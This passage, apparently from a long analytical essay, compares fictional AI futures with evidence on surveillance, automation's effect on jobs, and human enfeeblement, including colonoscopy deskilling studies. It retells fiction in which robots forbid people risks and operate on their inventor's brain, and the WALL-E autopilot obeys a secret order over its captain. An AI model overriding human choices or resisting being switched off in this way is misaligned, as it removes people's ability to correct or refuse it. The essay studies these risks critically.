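The closest real counterpart to Precrime is in Xinjiang, in north-west China, where the authorities have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Police there use a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the phone app that connects officers to it. The app directed them to investigate people for lawful behaviour such as using an unusual amount of electricity or avoiding the front door of their house. According to leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the same year, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the camps.

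Surveillance in Xinjiang combined automated sorting with a great deal of human labour. Officials ran checkpoints, visited homes and filled in forms about their neighbours. The case shows that even an inaccurate prediction can be useful to a government that wants a reason to detain people.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues matched records of local unrest across China with government purchases of facial-recognition systems. Local governments bought more of these systems after unrest, and places that had bought more then saw fewer protests under conditions that would normally encourage them. This is some of the best evidence that such systems help a government keep control. But purchases often come with more police and more money, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the cameras.

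In September 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation, based partly on tens of thousands of leaked documents, into how American companies helped build China's policing systems. The systems combine data on messages, calls, payments, journeys and power use to identify people the police consider a risk. A farming family in Jiangsu province had spent years trying to reach Beijing to complain about losing their land. Men repeatedly stopped them, often before they had set out, because the police expected them to make the trip.

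Language models extend automated surveillance from movements to opinions. *The Party's AI* (2025), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank with government funding, describes Chinese work on models for minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. These models would let the authorities follow public opinion in languages that few censors can read. In his 2009 introduction to Orwell's novel, the novelist Robert Harris wrote that the internet had made censorship harder than ever for governments. This view was common at the time, and people who held it assumed that there was too much text for anyone to read.

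OpenAI has been able to report some of this activity because the people involved used ChatGPT. In February 2025 it banned accounts that had used the chatbot to debug code and write sales pitches for a tool meant to collect social media posts about protests in Western countries and send reports to the Chinese authorities. In October 2025 it described a user who wanted help with a proposal for tracking the travel of Uyghurs and other people labelled high-risk. Neither report proves that the tools worked, and in both cases ChatGPT helped with paperwork and code rather than the surveillance itself. A third report, from February 2026, concerned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose notes described a campaign to harass critics abroad. The campaign still relied on many people, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

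Democracies use many of the same techniques under more legal restraint. London's Metropolitan Police places cameras in busy streets and compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. The system is supposed to delete the faces of people who are not on the list. The force reported 962 arrests and only ten false alerts after scanning more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. Eight of those alerts concerned Black people, though ten cases are too few to settle whether the software is biased.

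404 Media reported in June 2025 that US immigration officers had an app, Mobile Fortify, for identifying people by pointing a phone at their faces. In January 2026 the site reported that the app had given two different names for the same detained woman, both wrong. According to a March 2025 Axios report, the State Department has used AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas, so that it could cancel their visas. These searches need very few officials, and they are much closer to Orwell than the London cameras are because the officials are looking for opinions.

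Crime prediction has a poor record in democracies. Chicago's police drew up a list of people judged most likely to be involved in gun violence. In *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016), Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood followed 426 people on an early version of the list. The people listed were no more or less likely than similar people to become victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. The researchers suspected that officers had used the list to find suspects. Governments are still interested in crime prediction, although EU law now bans some forms of it. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch revealed that Britain's Ministry of Justice was studying how to identify people likely to commit murder, using police and government data. The ministry said the project was only research.

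### Does being watched silence people?

The best-known studies of self-censorship compare what people looked up online before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was collecting. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jon Penney found that visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell by roughly 20 to 30% after the revelations. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller drop in Google searches for words that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Even a small drop is striking, because looking up a fact is legal and almost never has consequences.

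By contrast, Sören Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, found that public interest in privacy rose briefly and then returned to about its old level, and that people's online behavior changed little in the long term. Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016), in *Under Surveillance*, reminded some of her 255 participants that the government monitors the internet, then asked whether they would comment on a Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder made people with unpopular views less willing to speak, but mainly those who thought the surveillance was justified. It had no noticeable effect on those who objected to the surveillance.

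Even harsh punishment doesn't silence everyone. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (2020), Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel found that Saudi critics who had been imprisoned mostly stopped criticising the government, but their followers did not, and some became more outspoken.

Surveillance may also do damage besides silencing people. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, compared East German counties on either side of old district borders, where the number of Stasi informants differed for administrative reasons. In counties that had more informants, people trusted each other less and voted less, even years after reunification, and they also earned less.

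The evidence supports a weaker claim than Orwell's. Surveillance discourages some people from some subjects, but it doesn't make a whole population control its facial expressions. However, researchers can't run such studies freely in Xinjiang, where the evidence would matter most, and most existing studies tested people who had little to fear. They also predate software that could plausibly read everything a person writes. Winston relied partly on the chance that nobody was listening at a given moment, and cheap transcription reduces that chance.

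### Companies, convenience and mistakes

In Orwell's Oceania, the state watches people to detect dissent. Today, much of the data about people belongs to companies, which collect it to sell advertising, set prices or improve a product, and don't care what anyone thinks of the government. Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, has argued since the early 2000s that Franz Kafka's *The Trial* is a better guide to this kind of data collection than *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Kafka's hero faces a court that has a file on him, won't tell him what is in it, and makes decisions that he can't contest. On this view, the typical harm is helplessness in front of an indifferent bureaucracy, which people can suffer even if they never censor themselves.

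Solove is right about how most data is collected, but Orwell is still relevant because governments can buy the data companies gather, without having to install telescreens in people's homes. In a report declassified in 2023, advisers to the US Director of National Intelligence described how American agencies buy commercial data, including location records, that could reveal as much as traditional targeted surveillance. Mass domestic surveillance was also one of the issues in Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

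People also install surveillance devices themselves. In February 2026 Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, ran a Super Bowl advertisement for a feature that uses AI to look for lost dogs across a neighbourhood's cameras. Many viewers saw that it might find people too. Within days Ring had dropped a planned partnership with Flock Safety, which runs number-plate cameras for police forces. People tell chatbots more intimate things than a doorbell camera would record. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it scans conversations for signs that a user plans to hurt someone, passes those to human reviewers, and may inform the police. Many people would want this, but it means a company is predicting violence from private conversations.

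It isn't clear how much this acceptance means. For *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker asked students at MIT for their friends' email addresses. Students who had said they cared about privacy handed over the addresses much more readily when the researchers offered free pizza. People may value privacy less than they claim. Another explanation is that a single disclosure looks harmless and nobody can foresee what a company will later do with thousands of them.

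Orwell's telescreen also seems never to mistake one person for another, as real systems do. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that American police had wrongly arrested at least eight people after a facial-recognition match, often without making basic checks such as looking for an alibi. Tests published by the British government in December 2025 showed that error rates also differ by race. At one setting, the software that police use to search for a face among stored photographs wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. Fiction in which the machines never fail leaves readers unprepared for such errors, and may even flatter the companies that sell real systems.

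Automated scoring can do similar damage without cameras. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes how the Dutch tax authority used a program to rate childcare benefit applications by fraud risk, and how the program gave higher risk scores to applicants who weren't Dutch citizens. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

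## Mass automation: from Player Piano to forecasts of white-collar job loss

In a mass-automation scenario, machines remain under their owners' control, as telescreens do, but the owners no longer want much from other people. This can happen without anyone being cruel, as long as a machine costs less than a worker.

Vonnegut did public relations for General Electric before he wrote *Player Piano*, and he got the idea from a milling machine there that ran on punched cards. In the novel, engineers have recorded the movements of a master machinist, Rudy Hertz, on a loop of tape that now runs the lathes without him. Hertz is still proud that they chose him. Bud Calhoun, an engineer, invents a gadget that does his own job, and the personnel machines dismiss him along with everyone else in his grade. The protagonist, factory manager Paul Proteus, suspects that machines will take over serious thinking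 next, after muscle work and routine work.

Hardly anyone in this America is poor. When a visiting foreign ruler inspects an average family, he finds a modern house full of appliances. The washing machine has broken, and the wife says she doesn't mind doing the laundry by hand because it gives her something to do. At the end, after rebels have wrecked the machines, a crowd gathers round a broken vending machine that sells an orange drink nobody much likes, and cheers when someone gets it working.

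Marshall Brain, founder of the website HowStuffWorks, published his novella *Manna* online in 2003. It begins in a hamburger restaurant, where a program called Manna replaces the manager before robots replace any cooks. It directs the staff through headsets, one small step at a time. The work now requires no skill, so workers are easy to replace. The Manna systems at different companies share their records, and a worker who loses one job may find that no one else will hire him. Once robots can see, most of the jobs disappear. The government moves the unemployed into cheap dormitories, where robots feed them and turn them back if they walk too far.

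The narrator escapes because his father once bought shares in a project in Australia. Robots there do the same work, but the residents own them in common and each receives an equal allowance. This contrast is the point of the book, since both societies have the same technology and differ in who owns it. But the Australian residents all bought a share or had a relative who did, and Brain never explains how a country full of non-owners could get from the dormitories to common ownership. The good society also implants a computer in each resident that can stop their body before they commit a crime, which Brain presents as a benefit.

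Ownership is still the weak point in hopeful accounts of automation. In 2025 Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who lead xAI and OpenAI, talked about a future where work is optional. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, objected in *AI leaders suggest 'optional' work on horizon* (Washington Examiner, 2025) that "it's not clear, for example, who the robots are working for".

### Income, bargaining power and standing

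A person who loses a job to a machine may lose income, bargaining power and social standing, and a remedy for one loss may not help with the others.

Income is the simplest thing to replace when people lose their jobs, because a government can send them cheques. The government in Vonnegut's *Player Piano* does something close to that, and he wrote the novel to show why it might not be enough.

Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms because the other side would suffer if you left. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. People can lose this power while they still have jobs and wages, as the restaurant staff do in *Manna* once the program has made them interchangeable. In the dormitories, they have no way to object to the food or the location because they have nothing to withhold. A shareholder in Brain's Australia doesn't need to threaten a strike because she has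 a right to her income. For the same reason, a benefit that a government can cut is worth less than a share that pays the same amount.

Standing is the respect people get, and feel they deserve, for being useful to others. In *Player Piano* a man's test scores are on public record, and everyone knows that the road crews do work nobody needs. Vonnegut assumed that money could not make up for lost standing, and there is some experimental support for this. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues studied 745 people in refugee camps in Bangladesh. Some received paid work, some received the same money without work, and a control group got neither. Work improved people's mental wellbeing much more than money alone did, and two-thirds of the workers were willing to go on working without pay. But people in a refugee camp have little else to do. The result may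 not apply to people with money, freedom to travel and a choice of pastimes, and retired people often manage well without a job. The effect of losing work probably depends heavily on whether everyone stops working or only the people whom others regard as failures.

### If machines take six tasks out of ten

Whether automation destroys jobs depends on how much it increases sales. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and its product takes ten tasks, each using a tenth of their time. If machines take over six of the tasks, each unit requires only 40% as much human work, so the firm needs only 40 workers to produce the same amount. To keep all 100, it must sell 2.5 times as much as before. If sales rise by only half, it needs 60 workers and the other 40 lose their jobs.

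More generally, if machines take over a share *s* of the work, output must rise to 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times its old level to keep everyone employed. The Washington Examiner article mentions an MIT estimate that AI could already replace 11.7% of the US labour market. If it did, a 13% rise in output would be enough. Output would have to double if half the work were automated and reach ten times its old level if nine-tenths were, while no increase would preserve jobs if machines did all the work.

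Customers might buy more because the price falls. In the most favourable case, wages are the firm's only cost, the machines are practically free and the firm passes on everything it saves, so the price falls by 60%. A customer who still spends $100 now gets 2.5 times as much, which is exactly the increase the firm needs. But if the machines cost half as much as the workers they replace, the price falls by only 30%, and customers would have to spend 75% more in total to keep everyone employed. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this kind of machine "so-so" technology. It is good enough to replace a worker, but it saves too little to make anything much cheaper.

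Demand has sometimes risen far more than 2.5 times. The economist James Bessen found that machines took over 98% of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of American weavers grew. By the formula, output had to rise fiftyfold to keep their number steady. Ordinary people had owned very few clothes and bought many more as the price fell. Later, when they had about as much cloth as they wanted, further automation reduced employment in textiles.

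Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 French firms, surveyed by the Banque de France in early 2026, expected larger productivity gains from AI over the next three years, a moderately negative effect on employment and no significant fall in their selling prices. If they are right about prices, their existing customers will have little reason to buy more unless the products improve.

However, if a company passes its savings on to customers through lower prices, they can spend the difference elsewhere, and if its owners keep the savings as profit, they can spend or invest them. This creates jobs in other industries, but those jobs may suit different people in different places. A shortage of electricians may do little to help a translator, for example, and Frazier says that government retraining programmes have not typically led to lasting employment.

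New tasks can also save jobs. In *New Frontiers*, David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of job that did not exist in 1940. AI has already created work in checking what models produce and in building data centres. Customers may also insist on a person for some jobs. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, gives nurses, therapists and pastors as examples in the same article. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) weighs the loss of tasks against the extra demand for labour that productivity can bring, and concludes that the net effect is still uncertain.

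Rising demand and new tasks could both stop protecting employment at the same time. Demand stops helping when prices hardly fall or people already have enough of the product. New tasks stop helping if machines can learn them as quickly as people invent them. A power loom could weave but couldn't repair itself, design a dress or run a shop, so the people it displaced could find other work. A system that could learn almost any job could do that other work too. People might still find jobs, because even very capable machines would be scarce and their owners would use them where they earned most, but those jobs might not pay enough to live on. In the 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. Horses could still pull a plough after tractors arrived, but hardly any farmer thought they were worth the cost of feeding.

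### "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis"

In February 2026, Citrini Research, a little-known firm that writes for investors, and Alap Shah, a technology investor, published a mass-automation story online in the form of an investment memo. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini and Shah, 2026) is written as if in June 2028 and describes an economy that AI has wrecked by working as well as its supporters had hoped. In a preface, reproduced by OODA Loop under the same title, Citrini and Shah call it "a scenario, not a prediction".

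The memo's scenario starts with AI agents that can do office work. Companies lay off white-collar staff, and their profits rise. Agents also shop on behalf of consumers, which ruins businesses that depended on customers being too busy to compare prices. The laid-off workers spend less or take worse-paid jobs, which pushes down wages in those jobs. Companies whose sales are falling cut costs by buying more AI and laying off more people, and the cycle repeats. The damage then spreads to the banks and funds that lent money to software companies, and to mortgages that depend on a steady professional salary. According to Baseline Crypto's *Is the global intelligence crisis a crypto opportunity*, a newsletter's summary of the memo, unemployment reaches 10.2% and the American stock market falls to 38% below its 2026 peak.

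Vonnegut's economy never has this problem, because planners make sure that people can buy what the factories produce. In Citrini and Shah's scenario, the market distributes income, so workers' lost income eventually hurts the owners as well. The workers displaced in their memo also start out better off than Vonnegut's, who were mostly factory hands. The memo's workers have degrees and large mortgages, and their spending supports much of the American economy.

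The memo came out on a Sunday and reached more than 20 million views on X. Share prices fell that week, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Prices can fall because investors believe a story or expect others to believe it, so the drop is not evidence that the story is likely. It does show that a scenario can affect markets long before its events could happen.

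Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. The firm argued that when technology lets an economy produce more at lower cost, real incomes normally rise because the same money buys more. It also argued that replacing most office workers would take an enormous amount of computing power. Growing demand would raise the price of that computing power, making people cheaper again for some tasks.

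This is a good answer to the claim that the cycle has no brake, but it is weaker on who gets the money. If workers spend 90 cents of every extra dollar and shareholders spend 40, each dollar that moves from wages to profits cuts consumer spending by 50 cents. Investment, lower interest rates or government payments could make up the difference. The memo's prediction holds only if all of these are too small or too late, which is the least convincing step in its argument.

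Workers can also lose out without a crash. According to the historian Robert Allen, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He calls this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s. A similar period of growth with lagging wages would fit the mass-automation scenario better than the memo's collapse does, and the rebuttal's argument doesn't rule it out.

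### Young workers in 2026

Three studies from the second half of 2026 look for signs of such losses in the United States, France and Canada. Each sorts occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or help with, and compares young workers in the most and least exposed jobs since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

| | What it measures | Most exposed jobs | Least exposed jobs |
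|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ages 22–25, to June 2026 | Number employed | Down 11% | Up 10% |
| France, ages 21–29, to March 2026 | Permanent hires | Down 28% | Down 7.5% |
| Canada, ages 15–29, to August 2026 | Hiring rate | From 3.2% to 3% | From 4% to 3.3% |

The American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), is the most detailed. It uses payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for other firms. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 onwards. The study found no general loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. The decline was confined to young workers. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs fell 11% from its 2022 level. It would have risen 10% if it had kept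 pace with the rest of their age group, so it was 19% lower than it would have been, compared with 15% a year earlier.

Firms produced this gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do a task for them, with no similar pattern where they mostly use it to help them do the task themselves. This difference is hard to explain by interest rates or a general slump in hiring, and it is the study's best evidence that AI is responsible.

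Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, called this reading of an earlier version of the data flawed. Exposed and unexposed jobs had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that exposed jobs were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

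Education is harder for the researchers to rule out as an explanation. Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When the researchers adjusted for the share of people in each occupation who had been to college, the difference halved to 9 points. When they also adjusted for interest rates and home working, it was 8 points, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons other than AI. Or AI may do graduates' work best, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample. The researchers call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the change.

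*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, combines official French records of hiring and departures with a survey of how firms use AI. The Banque de France, the country's central bank, published the findings in October. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, firms now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year on permanent contracts in the most exposed occupations, which include translation and journalism. Departures fell too, by 23% in the most exposed jobs and 6% in the least exposed, so the drop in hiring doesn't mean 75,000 fewer jobs each year. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Because fewer people are leaving, there are fewer vacancies, and outsiders find it harder to get hired.

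Statistics Canada used its labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that youth hiring fell by about a sixth in jobs with little exposure to AI but only about a sixteenth in jobs where AI could most easily replace people, the opposite of the American pattern. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, points to US tariffs and rapid changes in immigration as other influences. He also thinks employers of programmers may have hired too many people around 2020 and 2021. The Canadian study's wider age group also affects the comparison, because it includes teenagers with jobs in shops and restaurants, whom the American study mostly leaves out by counting only full-time employees.

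Other research suggests that the American result is not a quirk of one dataset. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, while the rates at which workers lose or leave jobs have stayed about equal. The Bank measured that change from 2019, so some of it may predate ChatGPT. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

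These studies mainly provide evidence about the step in which employers replace people with machines. This may have begun for one group, new entrants to exposed occupations. The evidence is fairly good in the United States and France and weak in Canada. The studies so far provide no evidence of the next step, in which total employment falls because neither demand nor new tasks make up for the lost jobs. They also do not show the falling pay on which Citrini and Shah's cycle depends, since the American study found that base pay had hardly responded.

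The evidence on bargaining power is indirect. French workers in exposed jobs leave less often, and some may be staying because they doubt they would find another job. Without a credible threat to leave, they would struggle to negotiate a rise. But they may also simply be content. Payroll records don't measure social standing, though a graduate whom no one will hire may lose it before ever having a job.

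The results also reflect how firms used the AI of the past few years. The American study's main measure of exposure relies on ratings produced with GPT-4, a model from 2023, and companies take time to reorganise around a new tool. Stable employment in mid-2026 is therefore weak evidence about employment in 2028, and even weaker evidence about the effects of systems that could do most office work unaided.

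Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer one clue about who might be affected next. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, such as textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. Rudy Hertz's skill at the lathe was tacit until the engineers recorded his movements on tape and used it to run other lathes. Companies now record much of what their experienced staff do, in emails, code and calls. If models can learn tacit skills from those records, age will give workers much less protection. If they can't, firms will still need experienced people in twenty years, but they are now hiring fewer of the beginners who would have gained that experience.

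## Passive abundance: from The Machine Stops to WALL-E

Common ownership of the robots, as in the Australia of Marshall Brain's *Manna*, would solve the problem of income lost to mass automation, but in a passive-abundance scenario the harm comes from the comfort that follows.

E. M. Forster published "The Machine Stops" in 1909. His characters live alone underground, each in a small room with buttons for food, music, a bath and conversation by screen. Vashti, who gives lectures on music, rarely leaves her armchair. Her son Kuno trains himself to walk long distances in the tunnels and climbs to the surface without permission. Years later the music begins to falter, the bathwater stinks, and beds fail to appear. People complain to the committee responsible for repairs and eventually learn that the repair machinery has broken down. Nobody alive understands the whole system, and when it stops,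 everyone who depends on it dies.

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), a world government grows people in bottles and conditions them to enjoy their work. They have casual sex, constant entertainment and soma, a drug with no hangover, but they still have jobs to do. Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers, explains that the government could easily cut the lower castes' working day to three or four hours. A trial of a four-hour day in Ireland led to unrest and heavier use of soma, so the government now holds back labour-saving inventions.

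The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) have orders "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They put the last part first and forbid anything that might injure someone. They won't even let Underhill, a salesman of rival robots, drive his own car. When their inventor, Sledge, tries and fails to destroy them, they operate on his brain, and he wakes up contented. Underhill hurriedly assures them that he is happy too.

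The autopilot in *WALL-E* (2008) also follows an order. Centuries earlier, the head of the company that built the ship secretly told the autopilot never to return to Earth. Plants have begun to grow there again, but the autopilot still obeys. The captain, who has had almost nothing to do, becomes curious about Earth, struggles to his feet and switches the autopilot off.

### Four ways comfort can do harm

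These stories run together four mechanisms, each with a different remedy.

Skills decay when people stop using them, as the passengers of *WALL-E* have lost much of their ability to walk by living in moving chairs. People can maintain their skills through practice even when a machine does most of the work, as airline pilots do by training in simulators. In Forster's *The Machine Stops*, people are weak partly from disuse, but also because the authorities killed babies who looked likely to grow up strong.

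Pleasure can displace purpose even in people who keep their skills. Huxley's upper castes do demanding jobs well, but their rulers have taken away serious art, free scientific inquiry, family and religion because these make people restless. More practice would not help them. Of the four, this is the hardest to call a harm, because the people affected would deny that anything is wrong.

A machine built to protect people may forbid them to take risks. In Williamson's story, Underhill still has skills and plans, but the robots won't let him use them. They have no bad motive. They follow an instruction that puts safety above everything else, which makes them a good example of the badly specified objective Russell describes. The remedy is to change the instruction or limit the machine's authority. Real examples are still mild. For instance, new cars in the European Union must have a system that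 reacts when the driver exceeds the speed limit, but the driver can override it.

Finally, people may no longer be able to repair or refuse the system they depend on. Forster's characters can complain about the Machine but can't mend it. Underhill's town managed well before the robots came, but it can't make them leave. *WALL-E* has a happy ending because the autopilot has an off switch and the captain can reach it. A society that can still repair or refuse its machines has a chance to correct the other three problems, so losing that ability could turn a comfortable decline into an existential risk.

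### How the idea entered AI safety

In *Human Compatible*, Russell warned that people who hand over more and more work to machines could lose the knowledge needed to maintain their civilisation. They would become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", a line quoted in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026). Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning what earlier generations knew, because knowledge was of little use unless somebody had it in their head. Machines that can apply knowledge themselves remove that need, and with it much of the incentive to study for twenty years. Even a perfectly obedient machine could have this effect, so Russell's technical work on off switches doesn't solve the problem. He calls for a cultural remedy in which people value autonomy, agency and ability for their own sake.

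*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, lists human enfeeblement as a separate type of risk. Slow decline could lead to sudden disaster, it argues, because people with weaker judgement might mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from more capable generations. Critch and Krueger propose tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and social skills to detect a general decline. Forster's characters have no such measures and get used to each new fault in the Machine.

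Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, discussed *WALL-E* in two papers. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) uses the film to show how AIs rewarded for being helpful could leave people weak and dependent while doing only what people had asked. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with two colleagues, adds competition as a cause, which the film lacks. Companies and armies hand over decisions because they fear losing to rivals that do so first, and people then have little reason to learn how anything works. Managers under this pressure might go ahead even if they see the danger clearly, whereas the film's passengers drift into dependence because it is pleasant.

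*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes enfeeblement as a feedback loop: people with weaker skills rely more on AI, which weakens their skills further. Such a loop doesn't have to end in helplessness. For example, someone who loses 10 points of skill might delegate more work and lose another 4 points as a result. If each later loss is also 40% of the one before, the total loss levels off at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. Skill collapses only if the losses don't shrink from one round to the next. Nobody has measured the actual percentage for any important skill.

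Rousse argues that Russell has misidentified what people stand to lose, and that the greater danger is that they stop caring about things. He describes caring as a set of skills that need practice: noticing what matters, putting it into words, committing to it without guarantees, and keeping promises to others who share the concern. An AI that drafts someone's arguments removes the stage at which a vague unease becomes a position they will defend. This shifts the worry from decaying skills to displaced purpose, which is closer to Huxley's concern than to Forster's. His account gives designers useful questions to ask about a product, but no way to measure the loss. Caring also isn't always good, since, as Rousse observes, drug cartels care about their business.

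*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) focuses on the ability to refuse. An organisation may have the legal right and physical means to switch a system off but be unable to do so because it has no other way to run its payments or its hospital. The paper's remedies are independent fallback systems, tested procedures for switching to them, and staff who keep their expertise. These measures cost money every year and look wasteful until the main system fails, so firms under the competitive pressure that Hendrycks describes would be tempted to cut them.

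### Doctors with and without AI

Some of the best evidence on skill decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Quality is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

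Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises their results. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the system arrived to 22.4% in the three months after. Over the 648 later examinations, that six-point fall means about 39 fewer patients with an adenoma detected, with a margin of error from about 10 to 68.

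Two other studies found no such decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes one by Okumura and colleagues, which followed doctors at a single centre for three years. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the other, in which 13 doctors in Norway worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a related but less well-tested measure.

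| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | No beginners | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Still using AI on other patients? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline over three years | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, since it appeared while the doctors were still using AI on other patients. But the doctors in Okumura's study were also still using AI, and their unassisted work did not get worse. Those with the highest detection rates even improved. However, Okumura's team included developers of the AI system.

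The Polish result may have causes other than AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the system arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that people with about 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. This fits an eye-tracking study Zhou mentions, in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking it. She also notes that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking.

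The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. Its less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the final stage, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in that stage. Among all 13 doctors, six got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

The studies suggest that AI can make some doctors less attentive when they work without it, but not that it destroys their skill. None of them followed doctors for a whole career or included anyone who had never worked without AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) came closest. It found that trainees who learned with AI performed better in their later examinations, but it had only six doctors.

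Patients may still be better off overall. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. A hospital that always runs the system would benefit even if its doctors got somewhat worse without it. But Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that such trials overstate the benefit, because using AI may make doctors worse at the unassisted examinations used for comparison.

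The trade-off is sharper where a machine does better alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors kept their independence, but on these cases they would have been more accurate if they had deferred to the model. Written cases leave out the examination and the conversation with the patient, but results like this will put pressure on hospitals to let the machine decide. Sánchez also reports that doctors trained in the weaknesses of AI still followed its wrong advice, so requiring a doctor to sign off may not catch many of its errors.

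### Effort, doubt and decisions

In experiments, a few minutes with a chatbot changed how people performed without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 354 Americans worked through 15 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 for the first 12 and then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had never had the AI solved 74% and skipped 11%.

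Part of that gap came from the design, which excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People who were bad at fractions could easily pass that test by asking GPT-5 for the answers. A second trial, with 667 people, tested everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was too small to be reliable. A third trial found a similar pattern in reading comprehension.

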